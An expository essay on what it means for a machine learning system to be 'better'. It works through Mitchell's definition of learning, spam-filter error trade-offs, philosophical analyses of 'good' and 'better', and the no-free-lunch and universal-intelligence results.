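# What counts as better for an AI system: whether learned systems can be said to improve

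## How machine learning defines improvement

Machine learning is the part of computer science concerned with programs whose behaviour comes from data. Someone building a spam filter can write the rules by hand, such as blocking any message that mentions a lottery and allowing any message from a known address. With machine learning, they instead collect messages that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail, and a training procedure adjusts the filter until its decisions match those people's decisions. Speech recognisers, medical image readers and chatbots are also produced by training. Their developers keep replacing them with new versions, and usually claim that each new version is better than the last.

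A claim that an AI system has improved needs a *standard*, a rule for deciding which of two versions is better. To set one, someone has to decide which tasks count, what to measure on them, and how much weight to give each kind of outcome. The system's *stakeholders*, the people whose interests it affects, include its developer, its operator, its users, the people it makes decisions about, and sometimes the public. They would not necessarily all choose the same standard.

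The difficulty goes deep in machine learning because the field's best-known definition of learning already has the word "improve" in it.

### Mitchell's definition

Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) defines learning as improving at some task with experience. More precisely, a program learns from experience E, relative to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance on the tasks in T, measured by P, improves with E. Courses still teach this definition. Wang's university lecture *Machine Learning Basics / Spam Filter* (2025), for example, opens with a version of it.

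Mitchell's example, as reported in a set of lecture notes called *Machine Learning*, is a program that learns to play checkers. The task T is playing the game, the performance measure P could be the percentage of games the program wins, and the experience E could be practice games against a teacher or itself. The program has learned if it wins a larger share of games after practice than before.

The percentage of games won is only one possible performance measure P. Suppose that out of 100 games the program used to win 50, draw 10 and lose 40, and that after practice it wins 45, draws 35 and loses 20. If P is the share of games won, performance fell from 50% to 45%, so the program has not learned. If P is the share of games not lost, performance rose from 60% to 80%, so it has. Under tournament scoring, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw, performance also rose, from 55 points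 to 62.5. Mitchell's definition determines whether the program learned once P is chosen, but it doesn't specify which P to choose. "The program learned" is therefore short for "the program learned relative to this T and this P".

In course notes on Mitchell's definition of learning, Riddle (1999) wrote that the choice of P, the performance measure, is "very important!!" She also pointed out that the definition is broad. A database whose users can update its entries meets it, because the updates count as experience and make the database better at answering queries, although few people would say that the database learns.

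Mitchell's definition leaves the performance measure, P, open, which has some merit. A fixed P would suit some tasks and make no sense for others, and requiring a P at least forces whoever uses the definition to write one down. *Learning Issues*, a section of an AI textbook, states that you need a measure of success to know whether an agent has learned. The Coleridge Initiative's *Machine Learning* recommends Mitchell's definition because it is "task-focused" and presents machine learning as a tool for improving "outcomes that we care about". However, that recommendation conflates P with those outcomes. P is a number, while the outcomes people care about are mostly not numbers, and it takes a good deal of work to express them as one.

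### Objectives, metrics, targets and proxies

Training changes the spam filter's internal settings in small steps to raise or lower one quantity, called the *training objective*. Squared error is a common choice. The filter might score each message between 0 and 1, where the correct score is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. A spam message that scores 0.8 is off by 0.2 and adds 0.04 to the total error, while one that scores 0.4 is off by 0.6 and adds 0.36. Training adjusts the settings to reduce this total.

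A *metric* is a number that people compute from the system's behaviour to compare versions. Accuracy, the share of messages that the filter sorts correctly, is a metric. The objective and the metric usually improve together, but not always. Suppose the filter blocks every message scored above 0.5, and training raises one spam message's score from 0.8 to 0.95 while lowering another's from 0.51 to 0.49. The squared error, which is the objective, falls by about 0.018, but accuracy also falls because the filter lets one more spam message through.

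Which messages the metric covers also matters. A filter could store every training message with its label, score 100% on those messages, and still be useless on new mail. So developers use a *held-out test*. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Machine learning* entry describes collecting a large set of examples, dividing it into two sets that don't overlap, training on one, counting the correct answers on the other, and repeating with different divisions. A system that does well on the training set but fails on the test set has *overfitted*, usually by relying on attributes that happened to accompany the right answer in training but are unrelated to it in general.

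A held-out test guards against memorisation but not against a change in the world. Wang warns his students that machine learning comes with a guarantee only when the training data come from the same distribution as the data the system will be used on. If spammers change their vocabulary in March, a test on February's mail doesn't measure how well the filter handles March's. Holding out examples also can't show whether accuracy was the right metric.

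The *target* is what the people concerned want from a system, whether or not anyone can measure it. Someone using a spam filter wants something like seeing the mail that matters without wading through the rest. Log files don't record this, so the developer uses a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the target. Here the proxy is accuracy on a set of labelled messages. There are often several layers of proxies. Squared error stands in for accuracy, accuracy stands in for agreement with what recipients would say, and the labels stand in for what they would say, though recipients may disagree about whether a newsletter is junk. Proxies can work well, and nearly all evaluation depends on one, but training hard on a proxy can improve it while the target gets worse.

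### Does learning imply improvement at all?

Before Mitchell's definition of learning became standard, researchers disagreed about whether such a definition should include improvement. Their disagreement bears on what we add by saying that a system has improved rather than just changed.

*Models of Learning Systems* (1978) reports that control engineers generally treated learning as the same thing as adaptation, and often pictured it as estimating the unknown parameters of a mathematical structure that the designer had chosen. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, also defined learning in terms of adaptation. In his 1983 chapter "Why Should Machines Learn?", he described it as change that is adaptive in the sense that it enables the system to do the same task, or others from the same population of tasks, more efficiently and more effectively the next time (quoted in Doyle, *On Rationality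 and Learning*, 1988). Marvin Minsky, another founder, defined learning more loosely in 1986 as "making useful changes in the workings of our minds".

On Simon's view, a system that does no better the next time has not learned, whatever it took in. He requires gains in both efficiency and effectiveness, though a system can gain one without the other. Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, distinguishes systems that only become more efficient from systems whose knowledge changes. A program that gives all its old answers in half the time belongs to the first group. If it also gets a few more answers wrong, it has traded effectiveness for efficiency and falls outside Simon's definition. Minsky's version avoids this problem by requiring only usefulness, but someone must then specify who the change is useful to and for what purpose.

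Scott (1983), in *Learning*, argued that the performance view is both too broad and too narrow. A man who puts a new blade in his razor will shave better the next time, but he has not learned anything by changing the blade. Scott also tells his readers that he was born on a Tuesday. They have now learned this, but it's hard to imagine any task they will do better as a result.

Scott answers the objection that useless facts shouldn't count as learning with the example of a visitor to a strange town who happens to notice where the public library is. The location is of no use to him until someone stops him a little later and asks the way there. But he learned it when he walked past the library, not when he was asked. Since usefulness depends on what happens afterwards, it can't be what makes the earlier event a case of learning.

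Scott also gave a real example, Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which was one of the earliest learning programs. When it trained against weak opponents, it became better at beating weak opponents but worse at beating strong ones. Scott explained that the program was in effect building a model of how its opponent plays, so practice against weak players gave it a model of weak play. Under Simon's definition, the program was learning with respect to one performance but not the other, although both came from the same population of tasks. Scott considered this a problem for the definition.

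His own proposal leaves performance out of the definition. He defines learning as "the organization of experience", meaning that a system learns when it builds a record of its past dealings with its environment that it can later retrieve and interpret. Under this definition, learning is not evidence of improvement. Samuel's program learned, but we would need separate evidence to determine whether it got better.

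*Learning*, an Edinburgh text, takes one of the positions in between. It requires a deliberate or directed change in a system's *knowledge structure* that lets the system perform better later on some given type of task. This excludes the razor, since a blade is not knowledge. It doesn't resolve the cases of the library or Samuel, because someone still has to specify the type of task.

Doyle wanted to keep the link between learning and value, and thought it was a serious mistake to define learning as building representations. Most of what we experience is not worth storing. Memorising the shape of the 20,000th leaf one sees wastes effort and clogs memory, and he would not call it learning. He proposed that learning is interpreting experience by making *rational* changes of mental state or operation, with "rational" in the sense of decision theory. For each change it could make, an agent can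 multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. The rational change is the one with the highest total, according to the agent's own beliefs and preferences.

Doyle doesn't discuss Scott's library, but his definition can be applied to it. The visitor can't know whether anyone will ask him the way, but he can roughly estimate how likely it is. If the chance is one in a thousand, remembering the location is worthwhile when the benefit of being able to answer is more than a thousand times the burden of remembering. Expected usefulness is therefore settled when the learning occurs, even though actual usefulness isn't. But Doyle, too, has to give up the tie between learning and actual improvement, because a change that is rational on the evidence counts as learning even if it turns out badly.

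Doyle also accepts that, on his account, whether a system has improved depends on who is judging and over what period. A method that ignores the system's own preferences may still be a rational choice for the designer who builds it in. A change that helps this week may do more harm than good over a year. Even getting faster at a routine task is not always an improvement. In the *Odyssey*, Penelope deliberately wove less cloth per day because finishing would have obliged her to accept that her husband was dead. Doyle concluded that no universal learning procedure exists, since any method will either be irrational in some respect or have its own biases about what to conclude.

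The lecture notes *Machine Learning* explain that the field links learning to performance because a system's performance is generally much easier to observe than its internal representation of the world. This is a sound reason to measure performance, which is a proxy for learning in the sense used above, but a weaker reason to think that learning consists in performance.

Mitchell's definition accommodates Samuel's case by making learning relative to a performance measure, P. Samuel's program learned if P is the share of games won against weak opponents, but not if P is the share won against strong ones. These results don't contradict each other, because a claim that a program learned is incomplete until P is specified. Scott's complaint about useless facts remains, but engineers who build systems for a purpose can live with it. They can't consistently adopt Mitchell's definition and then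 report that a system has improved without specifying P, as though improvement were a fact about the machine alone.

### A spam filter with two kinds of error

For example, a mail provider might train a new spam filter, version 2, to replace the one in service, version 1. It runs both on the same 1,000 messages, of which 200 are spam and 800 are legitimate.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
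| Spam missed, out of 200 | 50 | 10 |
| Legitimate messages blocked, out of 800 | 10 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 96% |
| Share of the spam that it caught | 75% | 95% |
| Share of blocked messages that were spam | 93.8% | 86.4% |

Each row correctly compares the same two filters. Version 2 makes 40 errors where version 1 made 60, so its accuracy is two points higher, and it catches far more of the spam. But it also blocks three times as many legitimate messages, and a larger share of the messages it blocks are legitimate.

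To get one verdict out of this, someone has to say how bad the two errors are compared with each other. Let a missed spam message cost 1 unit, and let a blocked legitimate message cost *r* units. Version 1 then costs 50 + 10*r* and version 2 costs 10 + 30*r*. Version 2 is cheaper when

10 + 30*r* < 50 + 10*r*, that is, when 20*r* < 40, or *r* < 2.

Version 2 stops 40 more spam messages than version 1 but loses 20 more legitimate ones, so it is better only if losing a legitimate message is less than twice as bad as letting a spam message through. At *r* = 1, the weighted errors total 60 for version 1 and 40 for version 2. At *r* = 2, both total 70. At *r* = 10, the totals are 150 and 310, so version 2 is more than twice as bad as version 1.

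Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, so a provider that compares its filters by accuracy has assumed that *r* = 1, probably without noticing. Few people would say that missing a message from a hospital is exactly as bad as having to delete an advertisement for watches. Testing the filters can't determine the correct *r*, because it depends on what people use their mail for and on what happens to a blocked message. *r* may be close to 1 if the provider moves blocked messages to a folder that the recipient checks every day, but it could be in the hundreds if the provider deletes them.

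Recipients get both effects: 40 fewer nuisances and 20 more missing messages. Someone who uses an address only for shop receipts is probably better off, while someone waiting to hear about a job probably isn't. A clinic sending appointment reminders gains nothing when the filter catches more junk, and three times as many legitimate messages now fail to arrive. For a sender who cares only about delivery, version 2 is worse whatever value of *r* a recipient chooses. People complain about the spam they see but often never find out about the message they didn't get, so the provider's complaint figures may well improve even if its customers are worse off on balance. Spammers lose most of all, but hardly anyone would count that against version 2, which shows that setting a standard involves deciding whose losses count as well as how much.

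Which filter is better also depends on the proportion of spam. Suppose both filters keep the same error rates, but only 40 of the 1,000 messages are spam. Version 1 now misses 10 of them and blocks 12 of the 960 legitimate messages, for 22 errors. Version 2 misses 2 and blocks 36, for 38 errors. Accuracy is 97.8% for version 1 and 96.2% for version 2, so the ranking has reversed even though the filters, the metric and people's opinions about *r* are unchanged. Version 2 is now better only if *r* is below one third, whereas before the threshold was 2. In Mitchell's terms, the task T has changed while the performance measure P has stayed the same.

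The statement that a filter improved can be true and useful even when people disagree about *r*. Suppose a version 3 misses 10 spam messages and blocks 10 legitimate ones on the original 1,000. Its weighted error total is 10 + 10*r*, which is 40 less than version 1's for any value of *r*. Recipients and the provider can disagree about how bad it is to lose a legitimate message and still agree that version 3 is better than version 1, and legitimate senders lose nothing. This judgment still relies on a standard on which both errors are bad, nothing else matters and spammers' interests don't count, but almost everyone shares that standard. There is no such agreement about version 2, and a listener told only that the filter improved can't tell which case applies.

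## What kind of claim "this system is better" makes

Someone who says only that a spam filter improved has not said by what standard. Whether that sentence is incomplete or just leaves the standard implied depends on how the word "better" works. Philosophers drew most of the useful distinctions while arguing about "good", and their examples were knives, drills and chess players.

### Why "good" doesn't work like "red"

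The British philosopher Peter Geach started the modern argument with a 1956 article, "Good and Evil". He distinguished two kinds of adjective by whether a sentence that combines one with a noun can be split in two. "This is a red book" splits into "this is a book" and "this is red", so Geach called adjectives like "red" *predicative*. "This is a big flea" doesn't split into "this is a flea" and "this is big", because a flea is an animal, and the split would imply that a big flea is a big animal. He called adjectives like "big" *attributive*.

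Geach claimed that "good" is always attributive. Suppose you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Together you know that it is a red car. Two people couldn't discover a good car this way, one finding out that it is good and the other that it is a car. Pigden's *Geach on 'Good'* (1990) quotes Geach's conclusion that "there is only being a good or bad so and so", and reports that he compared "good" to squaring. Squaring turns 2 into 4 and 5 into 25, and nobody thinks "squared" is ambiguous for that reason, but there has to be a number to square.

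The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the test a more general form, which *Is anything just plain good?* (Almotahari and Hosein, 2014) sets out. An adjective is predicative if, whenever something is an [adjective] thing of one kind and also belongs to another kind, it must be an [adjective] thing of the other kind too. "Red" is predicative, since a red car that is also a birthday present is a red birthday present. But a good tennis player who also plays chess may be a terrible chess player, so "good" is not predicative. Thomson inferred that there is no property of being good apart from being good in some particular way.

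"Better" needs separate treatment because it depends on the kind of thing being compared in a way that "bigger" doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Four Complications about Attributive Good* points out that the larger of two ants is also the larger animal, so we can forget which kind we had in mind when we compared them. But if Sue and Huw both dance and both play music, Sue may be the better dancer and Huw the better musician. "Version 2 is better than version 1" is therefore incomplete in a way that "version 2 is a bigger file than version 1" isn't.

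### Four claims that share a word

In the chapter "Instrumental and Technical Goodness" of *Varieties of Goodness* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright argues that to call a tool good is first of all to say that it serves some purpose well. The basic comparative claim is therefore that one thing is *better for a purpose* than another, whatever kinds of thing they are. For example, a knife with a heavy handle may be better than a shoe for driving in nails.

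*Better of its kind* builds on this. Von Wright held that some kinds have a purpose *essentially associated* with them, meaning that a thing must be able to serve that purpose to belong to the kind. A hammer must be able to drive in nails, so one hammer is better than another if it drives them in better. The heavy-handled knife may be good as a hammer, but that doesn't make it a good hammer or a good knife.

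*Better for someone* makes the claim relative to a person, so the same thing can be better for one person and worse for another. A knife with a small handle may be better for a cook with small hands and worse for a cook with large ones, even if they are carving the same joint. This is von Wright's sense, in which the person is the user. People discussing AI often use the phrase more widely, to mean that a change leaves a person better off whether or not they use the system. A spam filter that blocks a clinic's appointment reminders is worse for the clinic in this wider sense, although the clinic never runs it.

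A claim that something is *better simply* does not specify a kind, a purpose or a person. It means that one thing is a better thing than another, or that the world is better for containing it. Geach thought such claims were meaningless.

Pigden's example of a nuclear-armed missile helps distinguish the four senses of "better". A more accurate missile is better of its kind and better for the purpose of destroying a distant target. It may also be better for the government that owns it. Many people would still say that its existence is a plain evil.

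Von Wright also distinguished the English words "poor" and "bad". A deaf watchdog is poor because it doesn't notice strangers, while one that hears every stranger but also bites the family is bad. We call a tool bad mainly for its unwanted side effects. A new version of a system can therefore serve its purpose better and still have worse side effects.

### What makes a drill a good drill

Artefacts, the things people make for some purpose, look like the easiest case. Franssen, in *The normativity of artefacts*, explains their goodness in terms of reasons for using them. A drill is good if its features give anyone who wants the result of drilling, usually a hole, a reason to drill with it. This applies only to people who know the artefact's *use plan*, the sequence of operations that leads to the result, and who have the abilities and circumstances the plan requires. A good car gives a twelve-year-old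 no reason to drive it to school, and an electric drill is no use where there is no power. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that gives better answers only to carefully worded requests is a better tool for people who know how to word them.

Franssen says that one knife is better than another if the user prefers the outcome of using it, including the smoothness of the cut, the shape of the pieces, the effort and anything else that matters to them. Strictly, each judgment is about one person doing one task. When we say that a knife is better in general, we assume that other people would judge the cut by the same criteria. That assumption is usually safe for knives, but it is a large one for a system with millions of users.

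On Franssen's account, a thing's design history determines what kind of thing it is. He once owned a pair of nail scissors that were as good as useless, but they were still nail scissors. Early jet engines that blew up within seconds of ignition were still jet engines. Without this rule, he says, we could call a sugar cube a malfunctioning aeroplane. But whether someone has a reason to use a thing depends on what they want to do. A burnt-out iron makes a fine paperweight, and in one way a better one than a working iron, since nobody will need it for a shirt while it is holding down the papers. Dutch motorists once reported breakdowns from telephone boxes built along the motorways for that purpose, but they came to prefer their own mobile phones, which nobody had designed for it.

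Von Wright would instead exclude from a kind anything that can't serve the kind's purpose at all. This difference matters for broken scissors but hardly at all for two working versions of a program. On either account, the designer's intentions can't make version 2 better for a user who wants something else.

Franssen assumed for simplicity that each artefact has one function. He left open whether this is always true, and set aside large systems with no single user or form of use. A general chatbot is more like those systems than like a single-function tool such as a drill.

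### Is "version 2 is better" incomplete?

These distinctions suggest an argument, though none of the philosophers above gives it in this form:

1. "Better" needs a kind or a purpose to supply its standard.
2. A general-purpose AI system has no single purpose that does so.
3. So "version 2 is better", said without more, is incomplete.

The argument has a gap. Its first premise allows a kind to supply the standard, but its premise about AI systems rules out only a single purpose. On von Wright's view, a kind of tool gets its standard from the purposes associated with it, which narrows the gap. We still have to check whether some kind supplies a standard for AI systems.

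Defenders of plain goodness reject the claim that "better" always needs a kind or a purpose. Almotahari and Hosein report two standard objections to Geach and Thomson. One is that "good" may have two uses, as "famous" does. Someone can be a famous stamp collector without being famous, but Muhammad Ali is just plain famous. So showing that "good" is attributive in "good tennis player" doesn't show that it always is. The other is that even if English had no word for plain goodness, philosophers could invent one, as physicists invent terms.

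Pigden's missile example supports the idea that there are two uses of "good". A person can call the missile evil while admitting that it is an excellent missile. Geach might reply that the person has another noun in mind, such as "artefact". But if we judge artefacts by their efficiency, the missile is a good artefact too. Pigden thinks the idea of meeting requirements connects the two uses, since a good knife meets the requirements on knives and a good thing meets the requirements on things.

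Almotahari and Hosein answer with a new argument against plain goodness:

- If there is a property of being plain good, we can think about it.
- If we can think about it, we can express it by saying "this is good".
- If we can express it that way, we can also express it in a phrase such as "a good chess player".
- But we can't do that.

They support the last step by imagining that Torquemada, the Spanish inquisitor, played chess. We could call him a famous chess player even if he wasn't famous for his chess, but we would contradict ourselves if we said he was a good chess player and denied that he was good as a chess player. They conclude that there is no property of plain goodness, so inventing a word for it won't help.

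The questionable step is the one from "this is good" to "a good chess player". Pigden had already suggested that the plain sense might disappear there because a noun next to "good" makes listeners expect the attributive sense, so a speaker who meant the plain sense would mislead them. But a noun next to "famous" creates the same expectation, and a speaker can cancel it with a few more words. Pigden's suggestion doesn't explain why we can't do the same with "good".

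We don't need to settle that dispute to assess claims about performance. On Pigden's account, everyday uses of plain "good" still refer to somebody's requirements. Financiers who call a counter-revolution a good thing mean that it suits them. If "version 2 is better" works like that, we can ask whose requirements version 2 meets. There is also a moral use, where the requirements belong to nobody in particular. Pigden thinks this use makes sense but that nothing has the property it ascribes, so such claims are false. Even if he is wrong about that, running both versions on a set of tasks couldn't establish that the world is a better place with version 2 in it. So the premise that "better" needs a kind or a purpose is plausible for claims about performance, which are what developers usually mean.

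Another objection to the premise that a general-purpose system has no single purpose is that developers often describe their chatbots as assistants, and "assistant" looks like a kind with its own standard, like "general" or "doctor". Von Wright admits that a general has very varied tasks, but we still call some generals good. The objection is partly right. An assistant that misreads requests or invents telephone numbers is a worse assistant, whatever its user is working on. If version 2 makes these mistakes less often than version 1 and is otherwise the same, we can call it a better assistant without further qualification.

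But a system's kind doesn't let us rank every pair of versions. Pigden concedes in a note that conservationists, commercial farmers and their neighbours want different things from a farmer, so "farmer" doesn't set one clear standard. "Assistant" is even less definite, because an assistant's purpose is to serve other people's purposes. If version 2 drafts contracts better but explains homework worse, we can't tell from the word "assistant" which matters more. We could divide assistants into contract drafters and tutors, much as von Wright separates carving-knives from paper-knives, but he warns that we can't assume every kind will divide into a definite number of sub-kinds with one purpose each. The premise is therefore true only if it means that no purpose or kind settles every comparison, since some comparisons can be settled this way.

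In *Adjectives in context* (2001), the philosopher of language Zoltán Szabó argues that most adjectives are *contextually incomplete*, meaning that what they ascribe to a thing depends partly on the situation in which someone uses them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his view, speakers can use even "good dancer" to rank people by different standards in different contexts. A ballet company holding auditions and a wedding guest may both use the phrase correctly and mean different things by it.

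Szabó's point challenges the idea that naming a kind is enough, because "a better chess engine" or "a better assistant" may still leave the standard open. It also means that a sentence can make a complete claim without stating the standard, if the context makes it clear. When a dancer called Sue is on stage and someone in the audience whispers "Sue is good", nobody asks "good at what?". Similarly, if two engineers have spent a month trying to stop their filter from blocking legitimate mail, and one tells the other that version 2 is better, the standard is clear.

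Context can supply the standard for "better" when the speaker and the listener have the same purpose in mind and each knows that the other does. This is usually true of two engineers on one project. A company announcing a new chatbot to the public usually can't rely on context, because a programmer, a novelist and a nurse may each assume their own purpose and come away believing three different things, none of which the company has tested. "Version 2 is better" is therefore incomplete on its own unless the context supplies a standard or version 2 is better by every standard the listeners might have in mind.

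### A chess engine, a translation system and a chatbot

Von Wright treated success in competition as the primary sign of being good at chess, so a chess program that usually beats another is the better player. But even in chess, these comparisons may not produce a ranking. Program A might win most of its games against B, B most of its games against C, and C most of its games against A. Each pairwise claim would be true, but none of the three would be the best. Von Wright thought it a distortion to insist that "better" must always produce a consistent order.

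An engine is also a tool for the person who owns it. A beginner might want an opponent who makes human mistakes and loses about half the time, while someone preparing for a tournament might want the strongest analysis available. A stronger version gives the tournament player a reason to upgrade, but it may not give the beginner one. "A better player" and "a better practice partner" are different claims about the same program, and it would be odd to ask which is about its real purpose.

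With a translation system, we also have to say what the reader will do with the text. Suppose version 2 writes more natural English than version 1 but leaves out the word "not" slightly more often. For someone who wants the general drift of foreign newspapers, version 2 may well be better. For a lawyer checking a contract, a missing "not" could reverse an obligation, and smooth English makes the mistake harder to spot. Von Wright has a similar example of a carving-knife that cuts mutton well and pork badly. He allows us to say that it is both good and not good, in different respects, or to treat mutton knives and pork knives as separate kinds. The second option is more helpful to someone buying a knife, and a developer can similarly report separately on news and contracts.

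We can't finish such a list of uses for a general chatbot, because people keep finding new ones. Suppose version 2 writes working programs more often than version 1 but gives vaguer answers to questions about medicines. "Version 2 is better" is then a definite, true claim on a programmers' forum and a different, false claim on a hospital ward. In a general announcement, it might be either claim or neither. Some owners may also stay with version 1 because it is cheaper, without thinking it is better. Von Wright says that a buyer making this sort of choice is weighing the tool against everything else they want to do with their money.

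### Relative is not the same as subjective

Even if "better" depends on a standard, and people can choose different standards, claims of improvement need not all be matters of opinion. The truth of a *relative* claim depends on a standard. A *subjective* value judgment, in von Wright's usage, only expresses what someone likes or prefers, so that person can't be mistaken in it.

Von Wright's example is a man carving meat who says that the sharper of two knives is better because he wants smooth slices and believes it will cut more smoothly. His claim is relative to what he wants, but it could still be false, because the sharper knife might tear this particular meat. Mentioning the user doesn't make a claim subjective either, since a cook can be wrong about which handle suits her hands. But if a man calls a knife better just because it belonged to his grandfather, there is nothing for him to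 be wrong about, and von Wright doesn't count this as a judgment about how well the tool works.

The spam filter comparison fits this account. Which version is better depends on how bad it is to lose a legitimate message. Once someone has decided how much weight to give that error, they can find the better version by counting each one's errors. People who disagree about the weight can still agree on which version is better under each choice of weight.

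It can be hard to tell whether something is more useful or only more pleasant. Von Wright imagines a knife that feels nicer to hold, which might or might not help its owner cut more smoothly. Suppose most users prefer version 2 of a chatbot because of its friendlier tone. If the tone helps them follow its explanations, version 2 is better at explaining, and someone could check this by testing what they understood. If they simply enjoy the tone more, their preference isn't evidence that version 2 explains anything better.

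Von Wright also thought that "better" is usually less vague than "good". People may disagree about whether a cut is smooth and still agree about which of two cuts is smoother. But that comparison is clear because his carver cares only about smoothness. Suppose someone wants a chatbot's answers to be both accurate and short, and version 2's answers are more accurate but version 1's are shorter. Then "better" is unclear too, until they decide how much accuracy they would give up for shorter answers.

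The carver in von Wright's example takes for granted that he wants smooth slices and judges only which knife will produce them. His judgment can be true or false, but it doesn't settle whether smooth slices are the right thing to want, or what to do if others at the table prefer thick ones.

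## Whether any standard of performance is neutral

A standard that is neutral between tasks may not be neutral between people. Most of the standards computer scientists have proposed for learning systems try to be neutral between tasks, by counting every possible task equally, by giving simple tasks more weight, or by extracting whatever scores on many existing tests have in common. Such a standard could treat every task fairly and still suit one stakeholder better than another, so it might not settle the disagreement between the carver who wants smooth slices and the guest who wants thick ones.

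### Counting every possible task equally

A filter tested on one company's mail may work well only on that company's mail. Averaging over all possible mail, which seems fairer, doesn't show which learning method is better. David Wolpert proved this in 1996 with his *no-free-lunch theorem* for supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that come with the correct answers. The theorem concerns cases that the system didn't see in training. If we average over every possible way of assigning correct answers to those cases, counting each equally, all learning methods have the same expected accuracy. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates this with a performance curve for each classifier across all possible problems. The curves have different shapes but the same area under them.

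For example, three spam filters might each classify two unseen messages, A and B. The first has learned from its training messages to call both spam. The second does the reverse of whatever the training messages suggest, so it calls both legitimate. The third calls A spam and B legitimate. The table shows how many messages each filter classifies correctly under each possible labeling.

| True labels of A and B | First filter | Second filter | Third filter |
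|---|---|---|---|
| spam, spam | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| spam, legitimate | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| legitimate, spam | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| legitimate, legitimate | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each message is spam in exactly half of the possible labelings, so either verdict on it is right in half of them. This holds for any number of messages. With 20 unseen messages there are 1,048,576 labelings, and every filter averages 10 correct verdicts across them.

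Wolpert's later account, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), gives a more general formula. It uses two lists, each with one entry for every possible assignment of correct answers. The first list gives the probability of each assignment, and the second gives how well a particular method does on it. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the method's expected performance. A method is therefore expected to do well if it succeeds on the probable assignments. If all assignments are equally probable, it makes no difference which ones the method succeeds on.

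Wolpert applies this to scientists as well. Suppose two scientists use different procedures to choose from the same list of favourite learning algorithms. Each scientist, together with their procedure, is also a learning algorithm, so the theorem gives us no reason to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to the other's before we assume anything about the world.

The theorem also places conditions on the *loss function*, which assigns a penalty to each error. Counting correct verdicts satisfies them, but the earlier penalties of 1 unit for a missed spam message and *r* for a blocked legitimate one don't. Averaged over all labelings, the penalty is half a unit for letting a message through and *r*/2 for blocking it. If *r* is 10, a filter that never blocks anything does better on average than any filter that blocks something. So even an average over all possible tasks favours some filters over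 others unless someone decides that both errors are equally bad.

### Are real tasks like a random draw?

Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, calls Wolpert's uniform average question-begging, an objection he had already made with Peter Grünwald. If every labeling of the unseen messages is equally likely, each label is in effect a coin toss, whatever the training messages were like. It is then unsurprising that no method learns to label them, since there is nothing to learn.

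*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes the objection more precise. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs it. A million zeros have a very short program, while a typical record of a million coin tosses has none much shorter than the record itself. Almost all possible data are like the coin tosses, since fewer than one in 1,000 strings of a given length have a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. But such patternless data are very uncommon in practice. The paper argues that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure, that neural networks suit that structure well, and that Wolpert's theorem may therefore not restrict machine learning in practice.

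This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the theorem that no learning system is really better than another. But it doesn't preserve a neutral standard, because it gives up equal weights. The claim that structured tasks should count for more is about the world and is probably true, but giving them more weight favors systems that suit them.

Sterkenburg also describes a version of the theorem that uses no average. For any learning method, there is some possible source of data on which it will very probably do badly. A method guaranteed to learn well must therefore build in restrictive assumptions about its domain, which researchers call its *inductive bias*. These assumptions fit some situations and not others, so no method is best everywhere.

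Dotan (2021), whose argument Sterkenburg discusses, argues that without assumptions about the problem, predictive accuracy can't tell us which hypothesis to choose. Other scientific virtues, such as simplicity, would then need a justification that doesn't rely on accuracy, and moral and social values become natural candidates to guide the choice. Sterkenburg thinks she reaches this conclusion too quickly. Engineers can build in what they believe about a particular domain because they expect it to make the system accurate, which is a factual reason.

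He agrees that other considerations also play a part. One of his examples is a handwriting reader that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 and trained on zip code digits from mail passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Someone had to judge that Buffalo's mail was representative enough, and LeCun's team noted errors on writing styles missing from the training set. People who write their sevens differently from people in Buffalo would have had reason to prefer another sample, even if the engineering was sound.

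### Giving simple tasks more weight

If real tasks tend to have short descriptions, we could weight tasks by simplicity and hope that nothing is left to choose. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in 2007 with a measure they called *universal intelligence*. It applies to any *agent*, meaning a system that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions in response. The *environment* is a program that works out what the agent observes and how much reward it gets. An agent's score is

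Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 20 bits counts for about a thousandth as much as one with a complexity of 10 bits.

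Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. It still looks promising as an ideal, because it covers every computable task and nobody has to decide whether chess matters more than translation.

But someone has to choose the *reference machine*, the language in which the programs are written. An environment may have a short program in one language and a long one in another. Since a fixed translator program can convert any program from one language to the other, the two lengths differ by at most a constant. This constant hardly matters for long data, but it can matter a great deal here, because a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, and the environments with the shortest programs carry most of the weight.

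Suppose there are only two environments. Agent X scores 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent Y scores 0.3 and 0.8. One reference machine needs 1 bit for the first environment and 4 bits for the second, which gives them weights of 1/2 and 1/16. X then scores 0.46 overall and Y scores 0.20. With another machine that needs 4 bits for the first and 1 bit for the second, X scores 0.16 and Y scores 0.42, even though both agents behave exactly as before.

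Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that any computable policy, even one that performs the same action forever, can score as close as you like to the maximum under some reference machine. Such a machine gives a very short program to an environment that rewards exactly that policy and punishes any departure from it. Conversely, AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score under one machine, can come close to the lowest possible score under another.

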